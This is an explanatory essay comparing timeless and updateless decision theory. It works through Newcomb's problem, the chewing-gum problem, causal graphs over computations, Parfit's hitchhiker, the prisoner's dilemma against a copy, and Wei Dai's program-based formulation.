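# Updateless and timeless decision theory compared: updating on observations and the role of causality

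## Background: choosing when one's choice can be predicted

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its options will lead to. Its main versions agree about almost every ordinary choice. They disagree when someone predicts an agent's choice and acts on the prediction, because the choice is then correlated with facts it did not cause. Timeless decision theory (TDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) are two closely related proposals for such cases. Wei Dai posted the first version of UDT on the forum LessWrong in August 2009, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published TDT as a paper in 2010. Both dates are from Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*.

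TDT and UDT both respond to two older theories, evidential and causal decision theory. They differ largely in how much of those older theories each one keeps.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, tells it roughly as follows. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A Predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the agent's choice. It put the million in box B if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The Predictor has since left, and nothing the agent does now can alter the contents.

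| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. Under the principle of dominance, an agent should prefer an act that does better in every possible state of the world, and so should take both boxes.

Dominance reasoning is safe, however, only when the act has no bearing on which state obtains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. He overlooks that studying changes his chance of passing. In Newcomb's problem, everyone agrees that the act has no physical influence on box B, but they dispute whether physical influence is the only kind of bearing that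 counts.

### Expected utility, and the evidential answer

The usual way to compare uncertain options is by expected utility. The agent gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, for how much it wants that outcome. It multiplies each number by the probability of the outcome if it takes the option, and adds up the products:

EU(a) = sum over outcomes o of P(o if a) × U(o)

An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability if the agent takes that action. When vanilla ice cream is worth 5 and chocolate 10, a 30% chance of vanilla (1.5) is better than a 10% chance of chocolate (1). In the box problems, dollars can stand for utility. Evidential and causal decision theorists both accept this formula, but they interpret "if the agent takes that action" differently.

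Evidential decision theory uses conditional probability. The probability of A given B is the probability that both hold, divided by the probability of B. Suppose that out of 100 mornings, it rains on 20 and a sprinkler runs on 20 others, and the sidewalk is wet on those 40 mornings only. Before looking outside, one should put the chance of rain at 20%. Somebody who sees a wet sidewalk can rule out the 60 dry mornings. It rains on 20 of the remaining 40, so the chance of rain is now 50%. Conditioning on an observation, or updating on it, means replacing the old probabilities with the new ones in this way. Conditioning on the wet sidewalk does not require the wet sidewalk to have caused the rain, and it did not.

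An evidential agent treats its own act as one more piece of news. It uses P(o | a), the probability of the outcome given that it performs the act, and picks the act it would be gladdest to learn it had performed. With a Predictor who is right 99% of the time, the sums, which Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) also writes out, are these:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
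- Two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

So the evidential agent one-boxes. With these payoffs, it would still do so if the Predictor were much less accurate, as long as the accuracy exceeded 50.05%.

Conditional probability is undefined when the condition has probability zero, so an agent already certain that it will take both boxes cannot work out the value of taking one. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) therefore assume in *Functional Decision Theory* that the agent starts out at least slightly unsure of what it will do.

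### Causal graphs, and the causal answer

Causal graphs can distinguish a cause from a symptom, which conditioning cannot do. Yudkowsky takes both the graphs and the sidewalk example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The example's graph has five variables. The season has arrows to rain and to the sprinkler, both of these have arrows to the wetness of the sidewalk, and wetness has an arrow to slipperiness. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it, and its descendants are all the variables downstream of it. Each variable takes its value from its parents plus some independent noise.

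The arrows have testable consequences. Season and wetness are correlated, but someone who already knows whether it rained and whether the sprinkler ran learns nothing more about wetness from knowing the season. In the standard phrase, rain and sprinkler "screen off" the season from the wetness.

Suppose somebody wets the sidewalk with a hose. This is an intervention, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines as setting a variable by a process that overrides its normal causes and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. On the graph, we delete the arrows into wetness, fix its value, and recompute only its descendants. The sidewalk becomes slippery, but the chance of rain doesn't change. With the numbers above, P(rain | wet) is 50% while P(rain | do(wet)) is 20%, where "do" marks the intervention.

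English has a similar distinction, which Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* illustrates with a pair of sentences familiar to philosophers. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is an example of conditioning, since Kennedy was certainly shot. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is a claim about how history would have gone if that event had been different, and most people doubt it.

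Causal decision theory puts P(o | do(a)) into the expected utility formula. (Its defenders have several other formulations, some without graphs, which agree about Newcomb's problem.) In Yudkowsky's graph of the problem, the agent's state of mind at 7am has an arrow to the prediction, which has an arrow to the contents of box B. The same state of mind has an arrow to the agent's act at 8am. To evaluate an act, the causal agent cuts the arrow from its earlier state of mind to the act. Box B is not downstream of the act, so the probability that it is full, call it p, is the same under either option:

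- One-boxing: p × $1,000,000.
- Two-boxing: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

By causal reasoning, two-boxing has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than one-boxing, whatever the probability p that the opaque box contains $1 million. But a competent Predictor will anticipate this reasoning and leave the opaque box empty. Causal agents therefore usually get $1,000, while evidential agents, who take only the opaque box, usually get $1 million.

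Causal theorists know this, and usually reply that the problem rewards irrationality. A Predictor could just as well pay people for choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet, they argue, and nobody would adopt alphabetical choice for that reason. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the alphabetical case rewards a particular way of reaching decisions, whereas Newcomb's Predictor responds only to the decision, however the agent reaches it. This difference is real, but it will not persuade someone who thinks that by 8am the decision comes too late to matter.

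### The chewing-gum problem

An agent who follows evidential decision theory gets rich in Newcomb's problem, but the theory seems to fail in Yudkowsky's chewing-gum problem, a variant of Solomon's problem.

A study finds that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, against 10% of those who don't. A further study finds that most chewers carry a gene, CGTA, and breaks the deaths down:

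| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| CGTA present | 89% die | 99% die |
| CGTA absent | 8% die | 11% die |

(The headline figures are slightly inexact. If the table is right, at most 89% of chewers and at least 11% of abstainers die, but the discrepancy doesn't affect the argument.) Chewing lowers the risk of death for both carriers and non-carriers. Chewers die more often because the gene both makes people want gum and gives them abscesses.

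Yudkowsky does not say how common the gene is, so suppose that half the population carries it, and that 95% of chewers and 5% of abstainers are carriers. An evidential agent conditions on each option. It calculates a risk of death of 0.95 × 89% + 0.05 × 8%, or about 85%, if it chews, and 0.05 × 99% + 0.95 × 11%, or about 15%, if it abstains, so it abstains. A causal agent cuts the arrow from the gene to chewing and keeps its chance of carrying the gene at 50% under both options. It calculates a risk of 48.5% for chewing and 55% for abstaining, so it chews.

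Most people side with the causal agent. Abstaining would be good news about one's genes, but it would not change them, and the abstainer would give up some protection.

Evidential theorists can defend chewing the gum by appealing to screening off. Ellery Eells argued that an agent who notices an urge to chew has already learned from the urge whether it has the gene. Chewing then provides no further evidence about the gene and affects only the abscess, so the evidential agent chews. This argument is known as the "tickle defence". For agents who cannot observe their own urges, Eells proposed treating a tentative decision as the evidence, then reconsidering, and repeating this until the decision settles. Yudkowsky objects that nothing guarantees it will settle. Eells also held that the same procedure makes an evidential agent take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Evidential theory repaired in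 this way gives the causal answer to both problems, so it does not help those who want a theory that recommends both chewing the gum and taking only one box.

### Are the two problems alike?

A person can consistently want both only if the two problems differ in structure. Many two-boxers say they don't, because in each an earlier condition (the gene, the state of mind) produces both the act and the thing the agent cares about, and the act influences neither the gene nor the contents of the box. Allan Gibbard and William Harper said in 1978 that the two problems have the same structure.

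Yudkowsky argues that a causal agent's own standards distinguish Newcomb's problem from the chewing-gum problem. If the agent could irrevocably resolve to take only box B before the Predictor makes its forecast, it would do so, because the resolution would cause the Predictor to fill the box. The same agent would decline to make an irrevocable resolution never to chew gum, because no resolution can remove a gene.

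The argument is not enough to justify one-boxing. A causal theorist can say that the difference arises entirely because a resolution made before the forecast is a cause of it, while a choice made afterwards is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal decision theory describes a similar position, on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box but still irrational to one-box. Yudkowsky and Soares instead attribute the difference to the fact that the Predictor makes its forecast by modelling how the agent decides, which a gene does not do. They think this matters at the moment of choice as well as before it.

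### Actions, policies and two open questions

So far the agent has chosen between actions, but it could instead choose a policy, which assigns an action to every observation it might receive. For example, "take the umbrella" is an action, and "take the umbrella if the street is wet, otherwise leave it" is a policy. An agent that chooses a policy still responds to what it sees, but it may have compared the policies using the probabilities it had before it looked.

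Usually this makes no difference, but it does in a version of Newcomb's problem that Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher. Both boxes are transparent, and the Predictor fills box B if and only if it expects the agent to leave box A behind after seeing that box B is full. Suppose the agent sees a million dollars in box B. The textbook formulas for evidential and causal decision theory both condition on this observation, usually written x, before acts are compared. Taking only box B is then worth $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000. Even the evidential agent now takes both, because it can already see what is in box B and its choice gives no further evidence about the contents.

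An agent can instead compare policies using the probabilities that held before it saw anything. If the Predictor is right 99% of the time, the policy "take only B if it is full, both if it is empty" is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, while "take both whatever happens" is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. Agents who condition on what they see will rarely see a full box, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an evidential agent would pay for a blindfold. The objection is that an agent who sees a full box has nothing left to gain from leaving the other box, and loses $1,000 by doing so. This raises the question of whether an agent should condition on what it has seen before comparing its options.

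A separate question is whether the link between an agent's output and a prediction of it is a kind of causation, or something that a theory of choice can describe without causal notions. Two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048, will display 7336, and neither causes the other to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares think an agent and an accurate model of that agent are related in much the same way. If so, a causal graph with the physical act as the point of intervention is incomplete. The LessWrong post *Decision theory* describes three possible points of intervention. An agent that intervenes on its act takes both boxes. An agent that intervenes on its physical circuitry takes one, since the Predictor examined the circuitry. An agent that intervenes on the output of the abstract calculation it is running also takes one, and it can take account of similar reasoners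 who never examined it. Yudkowsky drew that output as a node in a causal graph, with arrows to the act and to the forecast. Dai did without the graph and asked what follows logically from the output.

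## Timeless decision theory, 2009 to 2010: the agent's output as a node in a causal graph

Yudkowsky begins his argument for putting the agent's output in a causal graph with an example about pocket calculators. He argues that an ordinary causal graph gives the wrong probabilities when two calculators carry out the same calculation, and he adds a node to correct them. He then represents the agent's decision by a node of the same kind.

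### Two calculators and one unknown product

Suppose two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to multiply 678 by 987 at the same moment. They are too far apart for a signal to pass between them before they show their answers. An inspector has examined both machines, transistor by transistor, and knows that they will work properly. She has not done the multiplication herself, but a reliable source tells her that the product is either 669186 or 669168, and she gives each a probability of 50%.

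Some statisticians would object that a product is a fixed number and has no probability. Yudkowsky replies that a die roll sealed in an envelope is just as fixed, yet people who haven't seen it still have to decide how to bet. He imagines someone forced to choose between a gunman who shoots if the product is 669186 and one who shoots unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row. The coin option is fatal 15 times out of 16, so a sensible person would choose the product, treating it much as she would any other even chance. Her uncertainty about the product is called logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about something that already follows from what she knows.

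The ordinary graph for the calculators has an arrow from the factory that made them to each machine's initial state, and an arrow from each initial state to that machine's display. Under the rules for causal graphs, if neither of two variables causes the other, and somebody knows the state of all their common causes (and has not observed any common effect), the remaining uncertainty about one must be independent of the remaining uncertainty about the other. The inspector knows both initial states completely, so the probability that both displays show 669186 should be 50% × 50% = 25%, and the two displays should have an even chance of disagreeing.

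The inspector expects the two displays to match, so her probability that both show 669186 is 50%, whereas independence would make it 25%. She might pay $1 for a ticket that pays $10 if Mongolia shows 669186, and another $1 for a ticket that pays $10 if Neptune shows 669168. But she would not pay ten cents for a ticket that pays $100 if both results occur, although independence would make that ticket worth $25. She would gladly pay $2 for a ticket that pays $2.10 if at least one occurs, because exactly one must. Under independence, the chance would be only 75%, and the ticket would be worth about $1.58.

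The graph needs a node for the result of the abstract calculation 678 × 987, with an arrow to each display. Nobody observes this node directly, but a person can learn about it from something that depends on it, such as either display or a third calculator, and then infer what the other machines will show. The same structure can represent calculators that occasionally malfunction. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a post from August 2009, Yudkowsky imagines three slightly unreliable calculators working out 123 × 456. If two show 56,088 and one shows 56,086, we treat the displays as imperfect readings of a single result, as we would with three thermometers in the same room.

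Yudkowsky claims that our uncertainty about a calculation is "causelike", meaning that it follows the same rules of dependence, independence and screening off as our uncertainty about physical causes. He warns against reading the new graph literally, as if a number physically caused a screen to light up. The node is part of a useful description of what somebody knows, and he doesn't think there is "a little Platonic calculation floating out in space somewhere". Fundamental physics doesn't include calculators either, he points out, but a graph with a calculator in it can still make good predictions. A reasoner who instantly saw every consequence of her beliefs wouldn't need the extra node, because she would already know the product.

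### The agent's decision as a node

The same argument applies to a decision if the computation that produces it runs in more than one place. A computation here is an algorithm with all its inputs fixed, so it has the same output wherever it runs. "Multiply 678 by 987" is a computation, while "multiply by 987" is only an algorithm, because its result depends on the number it is given.

To get a decision like this, Yudkowsky imagines Andy, a person whose mind runs on a computer, so others can copy it exactly. Andy faces Newcomb's problem. At 7am the experimenters copy him and his surroundings and run the copy through the whole experiment, including a recorded announcement that box B is already full or already empty. They put the million in box B if the copy takes only box B, and leave it empty otherwise. The original Andy hears the same recording and chooses at 8am.

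In the causal theorist's graph described earlier, the only link between the forecast and the act runs through Andy's state at 7am. But somebody who had examined that state completely, without working out what Andy will do, would still expect the copy and the original to choose alike. Knowing all about Andy at 7am, like knowing all about the factory, does not remove the correlation. So the graph needs a node for the output of Andy's decision computation, with one arrow to the choice Andy makes at 8am and another to the simulated choice, which has an arrow to the contents of box B. An observer who gives a 60% probability to Andy taking only box B must then give the same probability to the box being full, and so must Andy if he is guessing his own decision in advance.

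The Predictor can forecast Andy's choice without simulating him exactly, because a fast method can reliably give the same output as a slow one. When Carl Friedrich Gauss was a schoolboy, the story goes, his teacher told him to add up the numbers from 1 to 100, and he saw that the answer was 5050 without doing the additions one by one. A Predictor could also leave out details that don't affect Andy's reasoning, such as the colour of the walls. For a Predictor who sometimes errs, Yudkowsky draws an arrow with an error rate from the output node to the forecast.

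Because this graph lets the forecast vary with the agent's choice, it may seem to assume the answer it is supposed to justify. Yudkowsky answers this objection in another post from August 2009, *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, by returning to the calculators. Suppose the agent has inspected its own source code and the Predictor's, and neither the forecast nor the act causes the other. If the two are still correlated, the graph rules require a common parent that the agent has not observed. The unknown output of a known computation fits that description, and Yudkowsky invites anyone who disagrees to produce a different causal graph that fits the same facts. This is a good defence of the arrows, but it does not show that a decision maker should intervene on the output rather than on the physical act. Yudkowsky stresses that a person can use these diagrams to work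 out probabilities without adopting TDT.

### The formula

TDT goes further and makes the output node the point of intervention. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* sums this up as choosing as though one controlled the output of the abstract computation one is running, wherever else somebody runs or simulates it. In lightly tidied notation, the formula is:

Choose the A in Actions that maximises: sum over O in Outcomes of Utility(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

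The symbols mean the following:

- A is one of the available actions, O is one of the possible outcomes, and Utility(O) is that outcome's utility.
- "This computation" is the calculation of the formula itself. The agent decides by working the formula out, so the formula has to refer to itself. Yudkowsky calls this a "Gödelian diagonal", after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.
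- The arrow □→ stands for "if this were so, that would follow". To evaluate it, the agent sets the output node to A, cuts the arrows into that node, and recomputes everything downstream.
- P is a probability worked out on a causal graph that includes nodes for the unknown results of computations.
- The vertical bar means "given", and "rest of universe" stands for whatever the agent takes as fixed while it compares actions.

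In the notation used earlier, an evidential agent uses P(o | a) and a causal agent uses P(o | do(a)). A TDT agent uses P(o | do(output = a)). Some philosophers count any theory that uses causal notions as a causal decision theory, and Yudkowsky accepts that TDT is one by that definition.

In Newcomb's problem, setting the output to "take only box B" changes both the act and the forecast. With a Predictor who is right 99% of the time, the TDT agent therefore calculates the same expected payoffs as the evidential agent, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, and takes one box. The TDT agent gets these figures because the forecast is downstream of its output in the causal graph, whereas the evidential agent gets them because its act is good evidence about the forecast.

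Gary Drescher had pointed out a difficulty for an agent that cuts no arrows and simply asks what would follow if its computation returned A. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* discusses this difficulty. Suppose an agent has a numbered list of actions, each worth the same as its number. The agent works out that action 7 is worth 7. It then considers action 6 and reasons: "Suppose I choose action 6. I always choose the best action available, and I know of one worth 7. So action 6 must be worth at least 7." The inference is valid, but action 6 is worth 6. The agent has reasoned backwards from its supposed choice to the reasons for it.

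Cutting the arrows into the output node blocks this kind of inference. The agent may consider what its output would lead to, but not what must have led to it. Yudkowsky gives this as the reason TDT is built on causality. He adds that the cut may also be needed to prevent an infinite regress, in which the formula would have to predict its own output before it could calculate it. UDT doesn't use the graph, so it needs some other protection against Drescher's difficulty.

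### What TDT holds fixed and what it recomputes

*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* and its companion post on meta-circular decision theory also specify what "rest of universe" covers. The agent conditions on the initial state of its own computation, including its preferences and source code, which screens off whatever shaped that state. For example, someone's upbringing helps determine which person is making the decision, and conditioning on the initial state accounts for this. Given who she is, the decision is up to her, and she infers nothing more about her upbringing from supposing that she decides one way or the other.

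*Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* adds a rule about things the agent has already seen. If a fact is downstream of its output, the agent recomputes that fact for each option, even when it already knows how things turned out. The full rule is as follows:

| What the agent knows about | Example | What TDT does with it |
|---|---|---|
| The initial state of its computation | Its preferences and source code | Conditions on it |
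| The causes of that state | Genes, upbringing | Keeps what the initial state reveals about them, and infers nothing more from the supposed output |
| Other facts that are not downstream of its output | A coin that has already landed | Keeps what it knows |
| Facts downstream of its output | Its own act, a forecast of that act, the contents of box B | Recomputes them for each option, even if it has seen them |

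The post illustrates the last row with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds someone dying of thirst in the desert. He will take her to the city only if he expects her to pay him $100 on arrival. Both are entirely selfish, her reputation is not at stake, and he is good at predicting what people will do. Once she is in the city, an evidential or causal agent sees no benefit in paying. The driver foresees this, so he leaves agents of both kinds in the desert.

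A TDT agent in the city knows that it is there. But its rescue depended on the driver's forecast, which depended on the output of the computation the agent is now running. It therefore reasons that if it had decided not to pay, the driver would have left it behind, and it pays. It does not need to have promised or resolved earlier to do so. It would pay even if it had not known at the time that the driver was making a forecast, provided it later had good reason to believe that he had made a reasonably accurate one.

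A TDT agent updates on what it observes, except for anything downstream of its output. A coin toss is not downstream of its output, so the agent updates on the result. TDT and UDT therefore reach different decisions in cases that depend on a coin toss.

### Chewing gum

In the chewing-gum problem, one gene causes both the craving and the abscesses. The agent's output has no arrow to that gene, so the agent assigns the same probability to being a carrier whichever output it considers. If it has no further information about itself, it calculates the same risks as a causal agent and chews.

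Yudkowsky gives a fuller analysis because he thinks the usual telling is incomplete. If everybody reasoned causally, everyone who had read the research would start chewing gum, and chewing would no longer be a sign of the gene. To keep the correlation, he supposes that non-carriers decide by an evidential procedure and avoid gum, while carriers decide by a different procedure and chew it. A man called Louie doesn't know which group he belongs to. In Louie's graph, each procedure has a node for its output, with an arrow to the act of chewing. The gene determines which output a person acts on, but it doesn't affect what either procedure outputs, and neither output affects the gene.

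An evidential agent in Louie's place thinks that if he abstained, he would probably not have the gene. Louie can see that this is wrong, because if his procedure told people to abstain, everyone who uses it would abstain, there would be just as many carriers as before, and abstaining would no longer be a sign of good health. The carriers would also get more abscesses. The story about two procedures is contrived, but TDT's recommendation doesn't depend on it, only on the gene not being downstream of the output.

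*Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* reaches the same recommendation with a shorter argument, using cigarettes in place of gum. The argument is Eells's tickle defence: an agent that conditions on its initial state already knows that it wants to smoke, so smoking tells it nothing more about the gene. Eells thought that this defence also committed an evidential agent to two-boxing. It doesn't commit a TDT agent to two-boxing, because the agent doesn't yet know its output, however much it knows about its initial state, and the forecast still varies with that output. The argument does require an agent that can observe its own preferences, and the post concedes that the theory as formulated doesn't cover agents that can't.

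### A copy in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets nothing. A player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. A causal agent therefore defects, even against an exact copy of itself in the same situation, and each gets 1.

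When a TDT agent plays against its copy, its graph has a single output node with arrows to both players' moves. If the output is "cooperate", both cooperate and the agent gets 5. If the output is "defect", both defect and it gets 1. The players cannot choose differently, just as the calculator on Neptune cannot show a different answer from the one in Mongolia, so the agent cooperates. Yudkowsky presents this as a formal version of "superrationality", Douglas Hofstadter's idea that players who know they reason alike should expect to reach the same answer and pick the one that is best if they all give it. He claims only that TDT permits cooperation "under certain circumstances". If the opponent's move depends on neither the same computation nor a forecast of it, the graph has no arrow from the output node to that move, and a TDT agent defects.

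### The problems TDT is meant for

Yudkowsky intends TDT to give the best answer to every "decision-determined" problem, but does not claim this for every conceivable situation. A problem is decision-determined if an agent's payoff depends only on what sort of choice it makes, and not, for example, on its genes or how it reaches the choice. Newcomb's problem qualifies in the usual telling, though not quite in Nozick's, where the Predictor also leaves box B empty for anyone it expects to decide by flipping a coin. "Action-determined" problems are a narrower class, in which the payoff depends only on acts the agent has already performed. Causal decision theory gives the best answer to all of these, and TDT agrees with it. If TDT also gives the best answer to all decision-determined problems, it is reflectively consistent for them, meaning that a TDT agent expecting only such problems would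 have no reason to replace its decision theory.

A commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* soon proposed a counterexample. Omega invites someone to enter an AI in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs above, against AIs that run TDT. Omega's AIs know the entry's source code, but each is equally likely to meet the entry or another TDT player and cannot tell which. Suppose the entry is a causal agent, which is sure to defect. A TDT player then expects 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5 from cooperating, since other TDT players will cooperate with it, and 1 from defecting, since everyone will then defect. So it cooperates, and the causal entry scores 6. A TDT entry would score only 5, since everyone would cooperate. Even someone who follows TDT would therefore enter a causal agent. And if a TDT agent had to play in person and could rewrite itself first, it would turn itself into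 an agent that defects.

Yudkowsky replied that the game falls outside the class for which he had claimed reflective consistency. The TDT players respond to how the entry's choice depends on theirs, not just to the choice itself, so different algorithms face different payoffs. He also asked what would happen if the TDT players resolved to defect whenever somebody entered a causal agent, to remove the incentive to enter one. He said that which side gets to commit first in such a standoff was an open problem. The reply preserves the original claim but makes it less useful, because agents who can read one another's source code are exactly the kind for which a theory like TDT would be useful.

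### Why intervene on the output?

A causal theorist can accept Andy's graph and still choose by intervening on the physical act. One of Yudkowsky's arguments against doing so concerns Bob, a causal theorist who has watched a thousand games of Newcomb's problem. Whenever Bob sees a player take only box B, he correctly infers that the box holds a million dollars. When his own turn comes, he cuts his act off from its causes and calculates that he would get nothing if he took only box B. He therefore uses a different graph for himself than for everybody else. He also imagines a single computation having one output in the Predictor's simulation and another in his own head, which he knows is impossible.

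Yudkowsky admits that TDT agents also imagine impossible worlds. A decision computation has only one output, so all but one of the options an agent considers are contradictory. He argues that a TDT agent differs from Bob because it does not yet know which options these are, whereas Bob can see the contradiction while he is imagining it. But Yudkowsky also suggests a reply for Bob, who could suppose that some outside force, which the Predictor did not foresee, presses the button for him. This is not contradictory, and it is close to the usual meaning of an intervention on a physical act. The charge of inconsistency is therefore weaker than it first looks.

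Yudkowsky also argues that only a TDT agent can test its predictions by trying something different once, out of curiosity. Suppose box B was full in 63 of the last 100 games, and a causal agent therefore estimates a 63% chance that it is full now. The agent would prefer a third button that takes both boxes and also places a $100 bet that pays $500 if box B is full, because it calculates an expected profit of $215 on the bet. But the Predictor foresees that the agent will take both boxes and leaves box B empty, so the agent loses its $100. To avoid this loss, the agent has to know its decision in advance and expect an empty box. If it then tries taking only box B, it finds a million dollars there, contrary to its prediction.

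This exposes an awkward feature of causal reasoning, but it can't settle the dispute. As Yudkowsky says, experience can confirm or refute only predictions about the option someone took, and the theories disagree about the options nobody took. Since no one can observe these counterfactuals, he recommends imagining them in whichever way leaves the agent better off. That amounts to an appeal to results, which a causal theorist who believes that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality has already rejected.

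The dispute stems from the causal theorist's conviction that no choice can change what is already in the box. Martin Gardner sharpened the point with a version in which box B is transparent and contains a slip of paper with a large number on it. The agent gets a million dollars if the number is prime, and the Predictor has picked a prime only if it expects the agent to take just box B. No act of will can turn a composite number into a prime. Yudkowsky agrees, but says that nobody can change the future either, because there is only one future, and an agent's decision determines it. He proposes that decision theorists talk about determining outcomes instead of changing them, and he thinks a decision can, in that sense, determine something that is already fixed. Two-boxers can accept the new vocabulary and still reply that they care only about what a choice physically causes.

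### What the paper leaves out

The 2010 paper does not state TDT in full. Yudkowsky describes the core procedure in words but postpones the formal algorithm because he wants to add some steps related to Richard Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability. According to that idea, an agent should choose only an option that would still look best once the agent had settled on it. Yudkowsky also does not say how to assign prior probabilities to the possible results of a computation, and suggests asking a human mathematician for the time being.

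The larger gap is that neither the paper nor the posts give a general method for drawing the graph. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* lists hard cases, which include computations that depend on other computations, are only loosely correlated, or reason about others without simulating them. In philosophers' examples, the arrows are given as part of the story. An agent in the world would have to discover them itself, and Yudkowsky notes that the learning algorithms of the time could recover only small causal networks, even without logical uncertainty. Later work on what depends on an agent's output tries to fill this gap.

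Yudkowsky was not fully satisfied with the graphs he drew. Causal graphs suit chains of physical causes, where knowing the first event usually leaves the last one uncertain. They fit mathematical proofs poorly, because if A implies B, B implies C and C implies D, then knowing A settles D completely. For this reason he called his treatment of imperfect predictors "somewhat ad-hoc", and he suspected that the underlying problem was the use of causal graphs for relations between mathematical facts. He wrote that separating decision theory from causal networks was "a project beyond the ambition of this present essay", though Dai had already attempted it in August 2009.

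## Updateless decision theory, August 2009: choosing by logical consequences, without updating

Dai wrote his proposal because he saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish TDT soon. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), he combined ideas from LessWrong discussions with some of his own. According to Timelines Wiki, the post appeared on 13 August, six days before *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, and does not use the name "updateless decision theory".

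Yudkowsky had reached a similar idea by a different route. In the comments, he congratulated Dai on treating the consequences of a decision as the consequences of a program having a particular output, which he called the key insight behind his own theory. Dai replied that he got the idea from the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists. If they all exist, he asked, what consequences could a choice have except logical ones? He credited another contributor, Vladimir Nesov, with the idea of not updating.

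### Source code, input and output

Dai asks the reader to take the place of an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and to a string of bits, X, that holds all its memories and sensory data and is therefore its observation. It has to choose an output string, Y. Dai is asking what S should be, so "run S" doesn't answer the question of how to choose Y.

Dai then asks what would follow if S, given the input X, returned Y instead of another string Z. Any program that calls S with the input X would receive Y instead of Z, and someone who knew the program could trace how this changes the rest of its run. Dai calls these effects the computational consequences of Y.

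Logical consequences are a broader class, because they also cover programs that never call S. Suppose a program P′ calls a different subroutine, S′, which always returns the same output as S for the same input. P′ runs differently depending on what S returns. The dependence can also be partial. If S′ returns only the first bit of S's output, changing that output from 10 to 01 affects P′, but changing it from 10 to 11 does not. Or S′ might match S on only some inputs. Yudkowsky's two calculators are related in the same way as S and S′, but Dai describes the relation without a node or an arrow.

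To bring in the physical world, Dai treats the universe as a program that runs S as a subroutine, or more generally as a mathematical object with S embedded in it. Preferences about the universe become preferences about how this program runs. The agent may not know which program its universe is, so it has a list of candidates (P1, P2, P3, ...). Each has an execution history (E1, E2, E3, ...), the full record of what happens when the program runs. A utility function U assigns a number to each possible sequence E of these histories. If what the agent wants in one program doesn't depend on what happens in the others, it can use a separate utility for each program's history and weight each program by a probability.

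The decision rule is:

Choose the Y that maximises: sum over sequences E of P_Y(E) × U(E)

P_Y(E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if S returned Y on the input X. Y affects the sum only through this subscript, because each possible output has its own probability distribution. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the same quantity as M(X, Y, E), where M is the agent's "mathematical intuition", and requires that the probabilities for each pair of X and Y add up to one. He adds that M doesn't need full access to the programs' source code, as long as the agent knows enough to estimate how they would respond to its output.

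### Newcomb's problem as a program

The worked program in Dai's post is for counterfactual mugging, in which an agent's output matters in a world that it knows it is not in. But he also explains in the comments how S would deal with Newcomb's problem. If the Predictor simulates the agent exactly, the world program might look like this, where x is everything the agent remembers and perceives as it faces the boxes:

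```
def P():
    forecast = S(x)
    if forecast == "one box":
        box_B = 1000000
    else:
        box_B = 0
    choice = S(x)
    if choice == "one box":
        money = box_B
    else:
        money = box_B + 1000
```

The program calls S twice with the same input, once for the forecast and once for the choice. If S returns "one box", the Predictor fills box B and the agent gets $1,000,000. If S returns "two boxes", the Predictor leaves box B empty and the agent gets $1,000. The agent could get $1,001,000 only if S returned two different outputs for the same input, which is impossible. S therefore returns "one box".

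To model a Predictor who sometimes errs, we can replace the first call to S with a separate forecasting routine. The agent must then judge how probable each forecast is, given each output of S. If it judges the routine to be 99% accurate whichever output S returns, it calculates the same expected payoffs as a TDT agent and takes one box.

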